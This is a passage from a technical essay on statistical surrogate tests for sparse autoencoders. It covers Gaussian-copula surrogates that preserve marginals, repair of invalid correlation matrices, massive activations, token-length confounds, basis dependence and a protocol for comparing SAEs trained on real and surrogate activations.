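The problem can arise with just three spiky columns. Suppose A, B and C each have 1,000 spikes of equal height in a million tokens. Half of B's spikes coincide with spikes in A and the other half with spikes in C, while spikes in A and C coincide only by chance. The correlations are about 0.5 for A and B, 0.5 for B and C, and 0 for A and C. This correlation matrix is valid, with a smallest eigenvalue of 0.29. Solving for the Gaussian correlation of each pair separately gives 0.92, 0.92 and 0, which form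 an invalid matrix with a smallest eigenvalue of −0.30. If A and C both have a Gaussian correlation of 0.92 with B, their Gaussian correlation with each other must be at least 0.69.

*Parametric families on large binary spaces* (2010) describes the same shortcoming for binary variables, where it can arise with as few as three. It can also occur with mild marginals. Ghosh and Henderson discuss an example by Li and Hammond with three uniform columns and target correlations of −0.4, 0.2 and 0.8. For uniform columns, the Gaussian correlation is 2 sin(πr/6), where r is the target correlation, which gives −0.416, 0.209 and 0.814. These values are close to the targets, but their matrix has a negative eigenvalue.

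To find out how common such failures are, Ghosh and Henderson drew 15,000 correlation matrices uniformly at random in each dimension and tried to match them with uniformly distributed columns. The method failed for 524 matrices in three dimensions and for 10,428 in nine. By 17 dimensions, the failure rate was close to 100 per cent.

These rates do not transfer directly to activations. A uniformly drawn correlation matrix is almost singular, so a small change can make it invalid. *Correlation Matrices in High Dimensions* (Hansen, 2026) derives the exact distribution of such a matrix's smallest eigenvalue, whose mean is 1/137 in dimension 17. Activation matrices need not be so close to singular. But spikes distort correlations much more than uniform marginals do. The uniform formula never changes a correlation by more than about 0.018, whereas the pair A and B needed a change from 0.5 to 0.92.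 With heavy tails, even a target far from singular can lead to an invalid Gaussian matrix.

Numerical error adds to the problem in high dimensions. By Hansen's analysis, independent errors with standard deviation σ in every entry of a d × d matrix can shift eigenvalues by up to about 2σ√d. With 4,096 columns and σ = 0.001, the shift can reach about 0.13, which is enough to make many small eigenvalues negative.

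### Repairing the matrix

The usual repair replaces the invalid matrix with the nearest valid one, meaning the one with the smallest sum of squared differences between entries. In *the nearest correlation matrix*, Higham (2013) generally prefers a Newton method to find this matrix and recommends the slower method of alternating projections when there are additional constraints. A cruder option is to set the negative eigenvalues to zero or a small positive number and rescale the diagonal to 1. All of these repairs keep the marginals exact because they change only the Gaussian correlations.

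Repairing the matrix changes the Gaussian correlations that the targets require, so the surrogate's correlations miss their targets. The error is small in Li and Hammond's example, for which Kugiumtzis and Bora-Senta report repaired values of −0.412, 0.206 and 0.807. After mapping to uniform columns, these give −0.396, 0.197 and 0.793, all within 0.01 of the targets. Ghosh and Henderson chose the repair that minimizes the largest change to any Gaussian correlation. That change averaged 0.0057 in three dimensions and 0.0040 in nine. They conclude that the repair remains accurate as the dimension grows, but they tested it only with uniform columns and up to nine dimensions.

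The repair works badly for the three spiky columns. The nearest valid matrix has Gaussian correlations of 0.75, 0.75 and 0.12. At 0.75, only about 20 per cent of the spikes in A and B coincide, so the surrogate's correlation is 0.20 instead of 0.50. Gaussian correlations of 0.87, 0.87 and 0.50 also form a valid matrix, and they produce better output correlations of about 0.37, 0.37 and 0.05. The standard repair does not find this matrix because it measures distance between Gaussian correlations. For spiky columns, raising a Gaussian correlation from 0.12 to 0.50 hardly changes the output correlation, while lowering one from 0.87 to 0.75 reduces it from about 0.37 to 0.20.

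Shrinking the whole matrix towards the identity is simpler but affects every pair. *Parametric families on large binary spaces* adds |λ| to the diagonal, where λ is the negative eigenvalue, and divides everything by 1 + |λ|. With λ = −0.30, this reduces every Gaussian correlation by 23 per cent, including those between columns unrelated to the problem. The paper warns that this method can leave the variables almost independent, and that projection causes "troublesome distortions" when the matrix is far from valid.

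Hansen's result for large matrices is more encouraging. If independent random errors with mean zero are added to a valid correlation matrix, the nearest-matrix repair removes almost all of the squared error as the dimension grows, provided the errors are large and spread evenly over the matrix. For errors of size σ in d dimensions, his bound on the share that remains is roughly 8/(σ√d). With errors of 0.001 in 4,096 dimensions, the bound is far above 1 and therefore uninformative. He also notes that the repair can fail to remove errors concentrated in a few directions. Spikes cause such errors because they affect the rows and columns of the spiky dimensions.

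Massive activations could cause such a failure across hundreds of columns. Suppose one column has a spike at 0.1 per cent of tokens, and 500 otherwise independent Gaussian columns each shift upwards by 0.3 standard deviations at those tokens. Each of the 500 has a correlation of 0.0095 with the spiky column, and dividing by 0.107 gives a Gaussian correlation of 0.089. With 500 such correlations, the Gaussian correlation matrix has an eigenvalue of about −0.97. The nearest-matrix repair reduces the output correlations with the spiky column to 0.0060 and raises those among the other 500 columns from about 0.0001 to 0.0012. No pair is wrong by more than 0.004, but the largest eigenvalue of the output correlation matrix rises from 1.24 to 1.64.

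Liu's version of Ruscio and Kaczetow's method needs no separate repair, because whenever an adjustment would make the Gaussian matrix invalid, the code reduces the step by random factors until the matrix is valid. An impossible target therefore shows up as an error that stops falling. The code still adjusts each entry according to that entry's own error, so it may not find compromises such as the one for A, B and C, where the correlation between A and C has to overshoot its target to bring the other two closer to theirs.

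If the null hypothesis is true, the solved Gaussian matrix is positive semidefinite apart from sampling and numerical error. A large negative eigenvalue is therefore evidence against the null, and checking for one doesn't require training an SAE.

### What happens to coinciding spikes

Matching the covariance preserves coincidences between massive activations, because the few tokens where they occur contribute most of the covariance. If two columns spike at the same 0.1 per cent of tokens and are zero elsewhere, their correlation is 1. The Gaussian variables used to generate the surrogate then also have correlation 1, so all the spikes in the surrogate columns coincide.

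If only half of the spikes coincide, the probability that both columns spike at a token is 0.0005, and the correlation is

(0.0005 − 0.001²) / (0.001 × 0.999) ≈ 0.50.

The correlation between the two Gaussian variables U and V must satisfy P(U > 3.09 and V > 3.09) = 0.0005. The solution is 0.92, the value already used for A and B. The surrogate then has about 500 coinciding spikes per million tokens, as the data do, though at different tokens.

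These coincidences barely affect rank correlation. Suppose the two columns also vary independently at ordinary tokens, with a variance of 1, and the spikes have a height of 1,000. A spike ranks among the top thousand of a million values, however high it is. The table shows the effect of matching each kind of correlation.

| Correlation matched | Value in the data | Gaussian correlation | Coinciding spikes per 1,000 |
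|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (Pearson) | 0.50 | 0.92 | 500 |
| Gaussian scores | 0.006 | 0.006 | 1 |
| Ranks (Spearman) | 0.0015 | 0.0016 | 1 |

If the surrogate matches the correlations of ranks or Gaussian scores, its spikes coincide about as often as they would by chance. A test could then reject the null hypothesis merely because two massive activations occur together in the real data, which is already reflected in the covariance. Rank correlations are much less sensitive to extreme values, and for continuous columns the marginals do not restrict their range. But an SAE's squared reconstruction error depends on the ordinary covariance, so the surrogate should match that.

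Under the null hypothesis, the Gaussian scores would already have the underlying Gaussian correlation, so the two methods should agree. A pair with a correlation of 0.006 by one method and 0.92 by the other does not fit that hypothesis.

Matching the ordinary correlation distorts the dependence between columns at the remaining tokens. A Gaussian copula has a single parameter for each pair of columns, so it cannot make the spikes coincide and leave the other values independent. With a Gaussian correlation of 0.92, the ordinary values of the two columns in the table also have a correlation of about 0.92 in the surrogate, instead of 0.

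This effect is strongest when the spikes always coincide. For the earlier pair of dimensions that spike to 1,000 and −600 at the same tokens and are otherwise independent, matching the overall correlation of −0.998 requires a Gaussian correlation of about −0.999999. The surrogate then matches the covariance, and about 998 of every 1,000 spikes coincide, but the two dimensions are also almost perfectly anticorrelated at ordinary tokens. An SAE could reconstruct both from a single direction at 99.9 per cent of tokens, which makes this part of the surrogate easier to compress than the real data.

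One solution is to set the spiking tokens aside and match the covariance of the others, as the previous section suggested for first tokens. This changes the null hypothesis, because the surrogate no longer has to reproduce the timing of the spikes.

### How a few tokens determine the covariance

The estimated covariance is itself uncertain when the tails are heavy. For n independent tokens, the relative standard error of a column's variance is approximately

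√((κ + 2) / n),

where κ is the excess kurtosis. With a million tokens this is 0.14 per cent for a Gaussian column and 3.2 per cent for the spiky one. With 10,000 tokens the spiky column would have only about ten spikes, and the error would be 32 per cent.

Heavy tails also make correlations harder to estimate. If half of the spikes in two columns coincide, the correlation estimated from a million tokens has a standard error of about 0.014, compared with 0.00075 for two Gaussian columns with the same correlation. The true uncertainty may be larger, because tokens from the same text are not independent.

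In the extreme case, one token can determine a correlation. Suppose two independent columns of a million values have variance 1, and both take the value 1,000 at one shared token. That token adds 1 to each variance and 1 to the covariance, so the correlation rises from 0 to 0.5. No Gaussian correlation ρ reliably reproduces this 0.5, because a surrogate has a correlation of about (1 + ρ)/2 if the two extreme values fall at the same token and about ρ/2 if they do not. The average over many surrogates can therefore match the original correlation even when almost no individual surrogate does.

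Small errors also accumulate across columns. For 4,096 independent Gaussian columns and a million tokens, chance correlations are typically about 0.001. The true eigenvalues are all 1, but sampling error spreads the estimated ones from about 0.88 to 1.13, according to the Marchenko–Pastur law. Heavy tails can widen this range.

### Checks to report

The first check is the error for each pair of columns, which is the surrogate's correlation minus the real one. The average error hides the few pairs that matter most, so an analyst should also report the largest error and list the pairs that involve spiky columns separately. It also helps to report errors in covariance units, since the SAE works with the original values unless the analyst rescales them. For example, a correlation error of 0.01 between two columns that each have variance 1,000 is a covariance error of 10.

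Each error also needs to be compared with the spread across surrogates, because Kugiumtzis's time-series tests failed when the bias was small but the spread was even smaller. With 8.4 million pairs, some errors will look large by chance. If the errors were Gaussian and the match were correct on average, the largest error in one surrogate would be about 5.3 standard deviations.

Eigenvalues show errors that are too small to see in individual pairs, as in the example with 500 shifted columns. Comparing two sorted lists of eigenvalues is not enough, because the surrogate could have the right variances in the wrong directions. A stricter check measures the surrogate's variance along each principal component of the real data. It should include the components with the least variance, since a repair that removes negative eigenvalues changes the low end of the spectrum most. After any repair, these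 comparisons should use the finished surrogate, as *Unconditional and conditional simulation of nonstationary and non-Gaussian vector and field* does when it recomputes the correlations from the mapped samples.

The last check is to recompute both correlation matrices without the most extreme tokens, such as the 0.1 per cent of rows with the largest norms. In the example with values of 1,000 and −600, the real and surrogate correlations are both −0.998 when all tokens are included. Without the spiking tokens, the real correlation is about 0, while the surrogate's is still close to −1. Splitting the texts into two halves also checks the target itself. If a correlation differs greatly between the halves, a few tokens probably determine it, and a surrogate that matches it closely is reproducing an accident of the sample.

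## What the null hypothesis says and what a rejection means

A surrogate that passes these checks represents one precise null hypothesis, which is much broader than "the activations are Gaussian" and more specific than "the activations contain no sparse features". A rejection can therefore have causes other than sparse features, and some sparse features never lead to a rejection.

### The exact null hypothesis

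Let Xⱼ be the value in column j at a randomly chosen token. Under the null hypothesis, there are jointly Gaussian variables Z₁, …, Z_d and increasing functions g₁, …, g_d such that

Xⱼ = gⱼ(Zⱼ) for every column j,

and different tokens are independent draws. This is a Gaussian copula with arbitrary marginals. Liu, Lafferty and Wasserman (2009), in *The Nonparanormal*, define the same family in the opposite direction. In their definition, data have a nonparanormal distribution if some set of functions, one per column, makes the columns jointly Gaussian. They prove that this gives a Gaussian copula when the functions are monotone and differentiable. The marginals then determine the functions:

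fⱼ(x) = μⱼ + σⱼ Φ⁻¹(Fⱼ(x)),

where Fⱼ is the cumulative distribution function of column j, and μⱼ and σⱼ are its mean and standard deviation. The null hypothesis therefore has two ingredients, a set of marginals of any shape and a single correlation matrix.

Clusters in a scatter plot are compatible with the null hypothesis, provided they line up with the axes in the right way. Liu and colleagues give an example that starts with two Gaussian columns with correlation 0.5. They take the square root of the absolute value in one column and the cube root in the other, keeping the signs. The plotted result has several separate peaks.

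Converting every column to Gaussian scores makes the restrictions clearer. Under the null hypothesis, the scores in the other columns can shift the mean of column j's scores but not their spread. The earlier coin-toss example breaks this rule, because knowing x fixes the absolute value of y. The null hypothesis also requires uncorrelated scores to be independent. Chang, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Testing Independence and Conditional Independence in High Dimensions via Coordinatewise Gaussianization*, build an independence test on Gaussian scores so that it needs no assumption about how heavy the tails are. They point out that zero covariance between the scores implies independence only if the scores are jointly Gaussian. Their test measures covariance between scores, so it would miss the coin-toss dependence and sparse features that leave the columns uncorrelated.

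The null hypothesis also makes most joint extremes rare. By a classical result of Sibuya, if two Gaussian variables have a correlation below 1, the probability that one exceeds a threshold, given that the other does, falls to zero as the threshold rises. With a Gaussian correlation of 0.5, this probability falls from the earlier 5.4 per cent, for spikes at one token in 1,000, to about 0.45 per cent at one token in a million. *Asymptotic independence in higher dimensions and its implications on risk management* (Das and Fasen-Hartmann, 2024) confirms that the result holds for every pair of columns in a Gaussian copula of any dimension, as long as the correlation matrix is positive definite.

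They also show that it need not extend to larger groups of columns. Suppose Z₁ and Z₂ are independent and Z₃ has a correlation of 0.7 with each. If Z₁ and Z₂ both equal t, Z₃ has an expected value of 1.4t and a standard deviation of only 0.14. Z₁ and Z₂ are rarely both very large, but when they are, Z₃ almost certainly is too. The null hypothesis therefore allows some coincidences among many columns, but only those that follow from the correlation matrix.

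### Four examples in 100 dimensions

Four artificial datasets show what the test can and cannot detect. Each has 100 uncorrelated columns, so the underlying Gaussian correlations are zero and the columns of the surrogate are independent. The test statistic is the excess kurtosis along a direction v of length 1. For independent columns with equal variances, this is

v₁⁴κ₁ + v₂⁴κ₂ + … + v₁₀₀⁴κ₁₀₀,

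where κⱼ is the excess kurtosis of column j. If v spreads evenly over the columns, every entry is 0.1 or −0.1, and the sum is a hundredth of the average κⱼ. All the values below ignore sampling error, which is about 0.005 for a Gaussian column with a million tokens.

*Rotated sources.* This example starts with 100 independent sources. Each is zero at 99 per cent of tokens and equals 10 or −10, with equal probability, at the rest. A source has variance 1 and an average fourth power of 100, so its excess kurtosis is 97. A matrix whose entries are all 0.1 or −0.1 then rotates the data. This spreads each source equally across all 100 dimensions, so an active source moves every coordinate by 1, up or down.

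After the rotation, the sources are hard to see in the marginals, because each column has an excess kurtosis of only 100 × 0.1⁴ × 97 = 0.97. The surrogate keeps that value in every column, but along a source's direction its excess kurtosis is only about 0.01, compared with 97 in the data. This difference comes from the joint sparse structure the test is meant to find. In practice the analyst does not know the directions and has to search for them, using the same procedure on the data and every surrogate. Even a perfect search of the surrogate would find an excess kurtosis of at most 0.97, along one of its axes.

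In the outlier-dimension example, one source has its own column and the other 99 columns contain independent Gaussian numbers. As with the earlier spiky column, the surrogate keeps the full excess kurtosis of 97, so the test does not reject the null hypothesis.

*Aligned features.* If we use all 100 sources but leave out the rotation, each source is a column and the dataset satisfies the null hypothesis exactly. The surrogate is another sample from the same distribution, with 97 in every column, and no statistic can reliably tell the two apart. Yet the features are real, sparse and independent, and a sparse autoencoder could recover them. The test misses them because it detects only structure that involves several dimensions.

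In intermediate cases, where a rotation spreads m sources evenly across m columns, the surrogate's excess kurtosis along a source is 97/m², or about 24 for two columns, 6 for four and 1.5 for eight. The test therefore separates a feature from its surrogate more clearly when the feature involves more dimensions.

In the earlier example of token-norm variation, Gaussian rows are multiplied by 3 at a tenth of the tokens, which gives the data an excess kurtosis of 5.33 in every direction. The surrogate has the same excess kurtosis along each axis but only about 0.05 along an evenly spread direction, because it places the large values of different columns at different tokens. The test therefore rejects, although the data contain no sparse features or special directions.

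The difference between the data and the surrogate depends on the statistic. The largest excess kurtosis over all directions is about 5.33 for both, although the surrogate reaches it only along its axes, so a rejection based on this statistic would rest on a small difference. The average excess kurtosis over random directions differs widely between the two.

### Token length as a rival explanation

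Token-norm variation is the most serious alternative explanation to sparse features, because both put large values in many columns at the same tokens. *Iterative Gaussianization* (2016) describes two kinds of data that a single step can make Gaussian. The first kind only needs its marginals transformed along suitable axes, and the second only needs its row lengths equalised after the correlations are removed. The null hypothesis describes data of the first kind, with the model's own dimensions as the axes, while the varying-lengths dataset is of the second kind.

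Measuring kurtosis along random directions cannot distinguish the two explanations. Dasgupta, Hsu and Verma (2012), in *A Concentration Theorem for Projections*, prove that almost every low-dimensional projection of a high-dimensional distribution looks like a mixture of Gaussians with different scales. The distribution of the vectors' lengths determines the mixture, and their directions hardly matter. In the rotated-sources dataset, the squared length of a row is 100 times the number of active sources. It is 0 at about 37 per cent of tokens, 100 at another 37 per cent and 200 or more at the rest. The average excess kurtosis over random directions is 2.85, both for these data and for Gaussian vectors rescaled to the same lengths. Along the directions of the sources, the data have an excess kurtosis of 97, which shows that the lengths are not the whole explanation.

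Sparse features do not always change the row lengths. One of the theorem's examples places each data point on a single randomly chosen axis, always at the same distance from the origin. In 100 dimensions, the excess kurtosis along each axis is again 97, but nearly all projections look like a single Gaussian. Dasgupta and colleagues saw a similar contrast in real data. Most random projections of handwritten digits, news articles and speech sounds looked like mixtures of Gaussians with different scales, while the leading principal components suggested other departures from a Gaussian. The theorem's error bound grows when the variance is very uneven across directions, so it is probably uninformative for activations in which one column holds most of the variance.

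Image research offers a precedent for accounting for length. Independent component analysis (ICA) searches for directions along which the data are as independent as possible. On small patches of photographs, it finds filters that respond to edges at particular orientations, much like cells in the visual cortex. *Natural Image Coding in V1* (Eichhorn, Sinz and Bethge, 2008) found that ICA improved redundancy reduction by about 3 per cent for colour images and 2 per cent for grey ones, compared with a random transformation that only removes correlations.

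They then fitted a two-parameter model with no preferred directions, which describes only the lengths of the decorrelated patches. It predicted new patches better than ICA did. Relative to the random transformation, it saved 0.28 bits per component on colour images, compared with 0.16 for ICA. On grey images, the savings were 0.29 and 0.09 bits. At least in images, then, shared variation in length can account for more of the non-Gaussian structure than the directions do. The oriented filters are not necessarily artefacts, since data can have both varying lengths and special directions.

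### Checking the lengths directly

One can look for this problem before building any surrogates. Malevergne and Sornette, in *Testing the Gaussian Copula Hypothesis for Financial Assets Dependences*, convert each variable to Gaussian scores y, estimate their correlation matrix R and compute

z² = yᵀR⁻¹y

for each observation. This is the squared length after removing the correlations. Under the null hypothesis it follows a chi-squared distribution with d degrees of freedom. Because R is an estimate, they simulate 10,000 Gaussian datasets to find out how large a deviation chance can produce.

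For a Gaussian copula in 100 dimensions, z² has a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of about 14. In the varying-lengths dataset, z² averages about 76 for nine-tenths of the tokens and 320 for the rest, so a histogram of z² would make the departure from a Gaussian copula obvious.

Malevergne and Sornette applied the test only to pairs of currencies, metals and stocks, and it is much weaker on pairs than on data with many columns. They measured its power against the Student copula, which results when a single random factor multiplies all the Gaussian variables, as token-norm variation does. With 1,250 observations, they could easily detect a strongly varying factor (4 degrees of freedom) but not a mildly varying one (20). In 100 dimensions, the milder factor would be much easier to detect, because it would raise the relative spread of z² from 14 to about 35 per cent.

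Variables can lack a joint Gaussian copula even when every pair has one, so the justification given for testing pairs is wrong. For example, let x, y and w be independent standard Gaussians, then change the sign of w to match that of xy. Every pair is still independent and Gaussian, so a joint Gaussian copula would make all three independent. But their product is never negative, which is impossible for three independent Gaussians. The squared length z² = x² + y² + w² still follows its chi-squared distribution, so a good fit of the lengths does not establish the null hypothesis either.

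A bad fit can also come from very few tokens. For the German mark and the Swiss franc between 1994 and 1998, three of four measures of fit gave p-values of at least 31 per cent. The fourth, which is the most sensitive to the tails, gave 0.05 per cent, possibly because of a single outlier.

### Three remedies and their costs

The simplest remedy is to normalise each row to unit length before building the surrogate. This removes the 5.33 from the varying-lengths dataset and leaves most of the evidence in the rotated-sources dataset. If one drops the tokens with no active source, the excess kurtosis along a source falls only from 97 to about 74. The analyst should normalise the surrogate's rows too, because rows of exactly equal length are not Gaussian.

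A drawback of normalising is that the test no longer applies to the original vectors, which SAEs often train on. This may be acceptable, since transformer layers also take a normalised version of the residual stream as input. A worse problem arises when one column dominates the vector's length. Suppose 100 columns are independent Gaussians, 99 with standard deviation 1 and one with standard deviation 100. These data satisfy the null hypothesis. After normalising, each of the 99 ordinary columns has an excess kurtosis of about 11, because dividing by the length enlarges all of them together whenever the dominant column is near zero. Normalising has therefore created the kind of dependence it was meant to remove. Scaling every column to the same variance first avoids the problem.

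Another option, which leaves the activations unchanged, is to sort the tokens into groups of similar length, build a marginal-preserving surrogate within each group and pool the results. For the varying-lengths dataset, using two groups reproduces the 5.33 in every direction. For the rotated sources, the pooled surrogate has an excess kurtosis of about 3 along a source, still far below 97.

Estimating the correlations accurately takes many tokens. Even 10,000 tokens in 4,096 dimensions give a poor estimate. If the true eigenvalues were all 1, the estimated ones would range from about 0.13 to 2.7. With fewer tokens than dimensions, the estimated correlation matrix is singular.

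The surrogate also preserves each group's means and correlations, so once the groups are pooled it no longer has a Gaussian copula. *Tails of correlation mixtures of elliptical copulas* (2009) shows that mixing Gaussian copulas with different correlations can make joint extremes far more common than under a single Gaussian copula with the average correlation. For example, if two columns have a Gaussian correlation of 0.9 in half of the tokens and −0.9 in the other half, their overall correlation is zero. Yet when one column is in its top 0.1%, the other is also in its top 0.1% about a fifth of the time. The surrogate may therefore reproduce some of the dependence that the test should detect.

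Grouping by anything related to content is even riskier. If one group contained exactly the tokens where a source has the value 10, that source would become part of the group's mean, and the surrogate would reproduce it fully.

The last option is to add a norm-matched surrogate, which gives all the columns a shared length factor. One way to build it is as follows:

1. Scale every real column to variance 1, set aside the few spikiest columns, and record the length of each row.
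2. Generate Gaussian rows with the chosen correlation matrix.
3. Rescale each Gaussian row so that its length, measured after removing the correlations, matches one of the recorded lengths.
4. Rank-remap every column to its real values.

The surrogate data keep the marginals exactly and the lengths approximately. For the varying-lengths dataset, they reproduce the value of 5.33 in every direction. For the rotated sources, they give about 2.3 along a source.

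Setting aside the spikiest columns is essential. Suppose a row has a massive activation of 1,000 and 511 other values with variance 1. The row is about 44 times as long as an ordinary row. Matching that length would put extreme values of all the other columns at the same token, which does not happen in the real data.

The procedure also requires more computation, because the shared factor changes how the Gaussian correlations translate into output correlations. The analyst has to solve for the Gaussian correlations again, which Ruscio and Kaczetow's trial-and-correction method can do without a new formula.

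All three remedies can remove part of the evidence for real features, because sparse features can themselves cause some of the variation in length. They do so in the rotated-sources dataset, and they cause more of it if they tend to be active together. A rejection that persists after controlling for length is stronger evidence for real features, but if the rejection disappears, the features may still be present. The norm-matched surrogate seems the most useful of the three because it leaves the real data unchanged and allows comparison with the ordinary marginal-preserving surrogate.

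### Why the result depends on the coordinates

The rotated sources and the aligned features are the same dataset in two coordinate systems. The test rejects in the rotated coordinates, where the surrogate's excess kurtosis along a source is 0.01, but cannot reject in the aligned coordinates, where it is 97. Rotation changes only which marginals the surrogate preserves. The vectors' lengths, their covariance in any fixed direction and the number of sources stay the same.

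The outlier dimension shows the reverse. After the same rotation, the single spiky column contributes only about 0.01 of excess kurtosis to each of the 100 new columns. The new surrogate has almost no excess kurtosis along the outlier's direction, where the data have 97. The test detects structure spread over 100 dimensions, which is true in the new coordinates but misleading about the original ones.

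The varying-lengths dataset has the same distribution after any rotation, but its surrogate does not. Eichhorn and colleagues cite Maxwell's theorem that the only rotation-invariant distribution with independent coordinates is a Gaussian with equal variance in all directions. A surrogate with independent heavy-tailed columns therefore always has special axes, even when the data have none.

The analyst has to choose coordinates that fit the question. The model's own dimensions are the natural choice for asking whether a few extreme coordinates explain an SAE's results, because outlier dimensions and massive activations lie along them. In the hidden layer of a feed-forward block, the nonlinearity acts on each coordinate separately, so the axes have a clear meaning. The architecture gives the residual stream no such preferred axes, so two models that compute the same function could give opposite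 test results. A test result therefore describes the activations in the chosen coordinates and is not by itself evidence about what the model computes.

A convenient alternative is to shuffle each principal component of the real data separately. Different components are uncorrelated, so this gives a marginal-preserving surrogate in those coordinates, with no need for Gaussian correlations or matrix repair. But the marginals it preserves are those of the components, which match those of the original dimensions only where a component lies close to one axis, as PC1 does when a massive activation dominates. When several directions have equal variance, as in the four examples, the choice of components is arbitrary, which makes the result arbitrary too.

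Running the test both in the model's original dimensions and after a random rotation takes little compute and shows how much the result depends on the choice of basis. If the test statistic is higher for the real data than for the surrogate only after the rotation, the structure lies along individual dimensions. If it is higher by a similar amount in both cases, the structure involves many dimensions, although it could still come from variation in the lengths of the activation vectors.

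### Other reasons for a rejection

Errors in the surrogates can also cause a rejection. Kugiumtzis tested two recordings of a patient's brain activity, one taken hours before an epileptic seizure and the other during it. AAFT surrogates gave a rejection for the pre-seizure recording, but the data differed from the surrogates about as much on linear statistics as on nonlinear ones. The surrogates had the wrong autocorrelation, so the rejection was not evidence of nonlinear structure. With his own surrogates, the pre-seizure recording gave no rejection. The seizure recording differed from its surrogates by less than two standard deviations on the linear statistics and by about five on the nonlinear ones, which is the pattern a meaningful rejection should have. For activations, the counterpart of a linear statistic is one that depends only on the covariance.

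Real dependence need not be sparse, either. Suppose two columns hold the cosine and sine of an angle that varies uniformly, as they might for a feature that represents the time of day. The columns are uncorrelated but far from independent, since their squares always add to 1. Their excess kurtosis is −1.5 in every direction, while the surrogate has −0.75 along the diagonal. A test that rejects only for large kurtosis would not detect this difference, but a two-sided test or a test based on reconstruction error could reject because of it.

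Real activations are unlikely to satisfy the null hypothesis exactly, and with a million tokens even a trivial departure from a Gaussian copula can produce the smallest possible p-value. A rejection is therefore not surprising, and the size of the difference between the data and the surrogate is more informative. For example, an excess kurtosis of 97 in the data and 0.01 in the surrogate is a much larger difference than 0.06 and 0.01, though both can give p = 0.05 with 19 surrogates.

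### Comparing a series of surrogates

It takes more than one comparison to show which property of the data explains a result. Comparing several surrogates can show this because particular pairs differ in only one respect. The four surrogates in the series are a separate shuffle of each column, the covariance-matched Gaussian surrogate, the marginal-preserving surrogate and the norm-matched surrogate.

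| Comparison | What the difference isolates |
|---|---|
| Real data and column shuffle | All dependence between columns, including covariance |
| Column shuffle and marginal-preserving surrogate | The effect of covariance, with the marginals held fixed |
| Gaussian and marginal-preserving surrogates | The effect of the marginals, with the covariance held fixed |
| Marginal-preserving and norm-matched surrogates | The effect of shared variation in token length |
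| Norm-matched surrogate and real data | Dependence that marginals, covariance and length do not explain |

The column shuffle and the Gaussian surrogate differ in both marginals and covariance, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of either. The other comparisons are also confounded unless the surrogates match their targets well. For instance, if the marginal-preserving surrogate has a covariance error, its difference from the Gaussian surrogate reflects both that error and the heavy tails.

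The next table shows the series applied to the four datasets. The values are excess kurtosis, measured along a source for the rotated sources, along a spiky column for the outlier dimension and the aligned features, and along an evenly spread direction for the varying lengths.

| Dataset | Real data | Column shuffle | Gaussian | Marginal-preserving | Norm-matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated sources | 97 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.01 | 2.3 |
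| Outlier dimension | 97 | 97 | 0 | 97 | 97 |
| Aligned features | 97 | 97 | 0 | 97 | 97 |
| Varying lengths | 5.33 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.05 | 5.33 |

The column shuffle and the marginal-preserving surrogate agree here only because the columns are uncorrelated. In real activations they would differ, sometimes greatly.

Only the rotated sources exceed every surrogate. The outlier dimension and the aligned features give identical rows because this statistic is computed one column at a time. Counting the heavy-tailed columns distinguishes them, since one dataset has a single such column and the other has 100. Neither the count nor the series shows whether a spiky column is a meaningful feature or a constant that the model uses internally. Finding out requires looking at the tokens where the spikes occur and at what changes when the spikes are removed.

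Covariance, heavy tails and length variation can interact, so the apparent effect of each depends on which properties the surrogate already has. For example, adding the real marginals may change an SAE's reconstruction error by one amount if the surrogate is Gaussian and by another if it already has the real lengths. The differences between surrogates therefore can't be treated as shares of a total effect, and an analyst should report the statistic for every surrogate in the series, with its spread over repeated draws, instead of only the differences.

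## Running the test with a sparse autoencoder

The test involves training SAEs on the real activations and on each surrogate, then ranking the real data's score among the surrogate scores. The protocol below is a proposal. The best evidence on which scores to trust comes from *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), in which Delisle and Tan trained SAEs on ten language models without using surrogates.

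### The protocol

1. Choose a model, a layer and a set of documents. Split the documents into a training set and a held-out set.
2. Fix the SAE's width, sparsity and training settings, the number of surrogates and the main statistic before looking at any results.
3. Build surrogates of the training and held-out matrices, and check their marginals and covariance.
4. Compare the real and surrogate data on a linear statistic, which depends only on the covariance. Repair the surrogates if they differ.
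5. Train SAEs with identical settings on the real and surrogate training data.
6. Compute the main statistic for each SAE on held-out data of the kind it was trained on.
7. Repeat over several SAE seeds and surrogate draws, and rank the real result among the surrogate results.

How strongly massive activations affect the test depends largely on the layer. In Pythia-160M, Delisle and Tan found that PC1 held 10 per cent of the variance after the first layer, 93 per cent after the fourth and only 6 per cent after the final normalisation. In untrained copies of the model, it never held more than about 5 per cent. The control matters most in a middle layer, and a layer where PC1 holds little of the variance makes a useful contrast.

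The held-out surrogates should take their marginals and correlations from the held-out documents. If they took them from the training documents, the subject matter would change between training and testing for the real SAE but not for the surrogate SAEs.

### Tokens from one document are not independent

Under the null hypothesis, rows are independent draws, but tokens in the same document share a topic and often a sentence. In *Deep Latents, Long Memory*, Cagnetta and Acevedo (2026) measured the average dot product between standardised activations a given number of tokens apart. In Gemma 2 9B, this correlation decayed more slowly with distance in deeper layers. The correlation fell when they removed SAE features that stay active over long stretches of text.

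Spacing out the tokens within a document does not fully solve the problem. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that features persist longer in natural documents than in a shuffled control that keeps individual sentences intact, so some of the dependence extends beyond the sentence. In *Priors in Time*, Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025) found that the preceding 500 tokens could account for up to 80 per cent of the variance of a token's activation. Part of that is automatic, because 500 linearly independent vectors span 500 dimensions. In a 2,048-dimensional space, those would capture about 24 per cent of the variance of a vector with no preferred direction.

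A standard formula shows how much this matters. If each document supplies m tokens and any two of them have correlation r, then n tokens carry about as much information about an average as

n / (1 + (m − 1)r)

independent ones. With 5 million tokens, 128 per document and an assumed r of 0.1, that is about 365,000. An average over the real tokens then varies 3.7 times as much between samples as an average over independent surrogate rows. A one-sided test with 19 surrogates could reject a true null hypothesis about 31 per cent of the time instead of 5. The actual rate would probably be lower, since each surrogate copies the marginals and covariance of the real sample and so shares some of its chance variation.

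Taking fewer tokens from more documents reduces the problem. With eight tokens per document, the divisor falls from 13.7 to 1.7, but 5 million tokens then require 625,000 documents. If that many are not available, the analyst can resample whole documents to estimate how much the real statistic varies, as Delisle and Tan did with the 75 articles they used to rank features. The analyst can also use a surrogate that keeps correlation along the token sequence, as described earlier.

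The split between training and held-out data must also follow document boundaries. If tokens from one document appear in both sets, the real SAE is tested on data closely related to its training data, which gives it an advantage that independent surrogate rows cannot provide.

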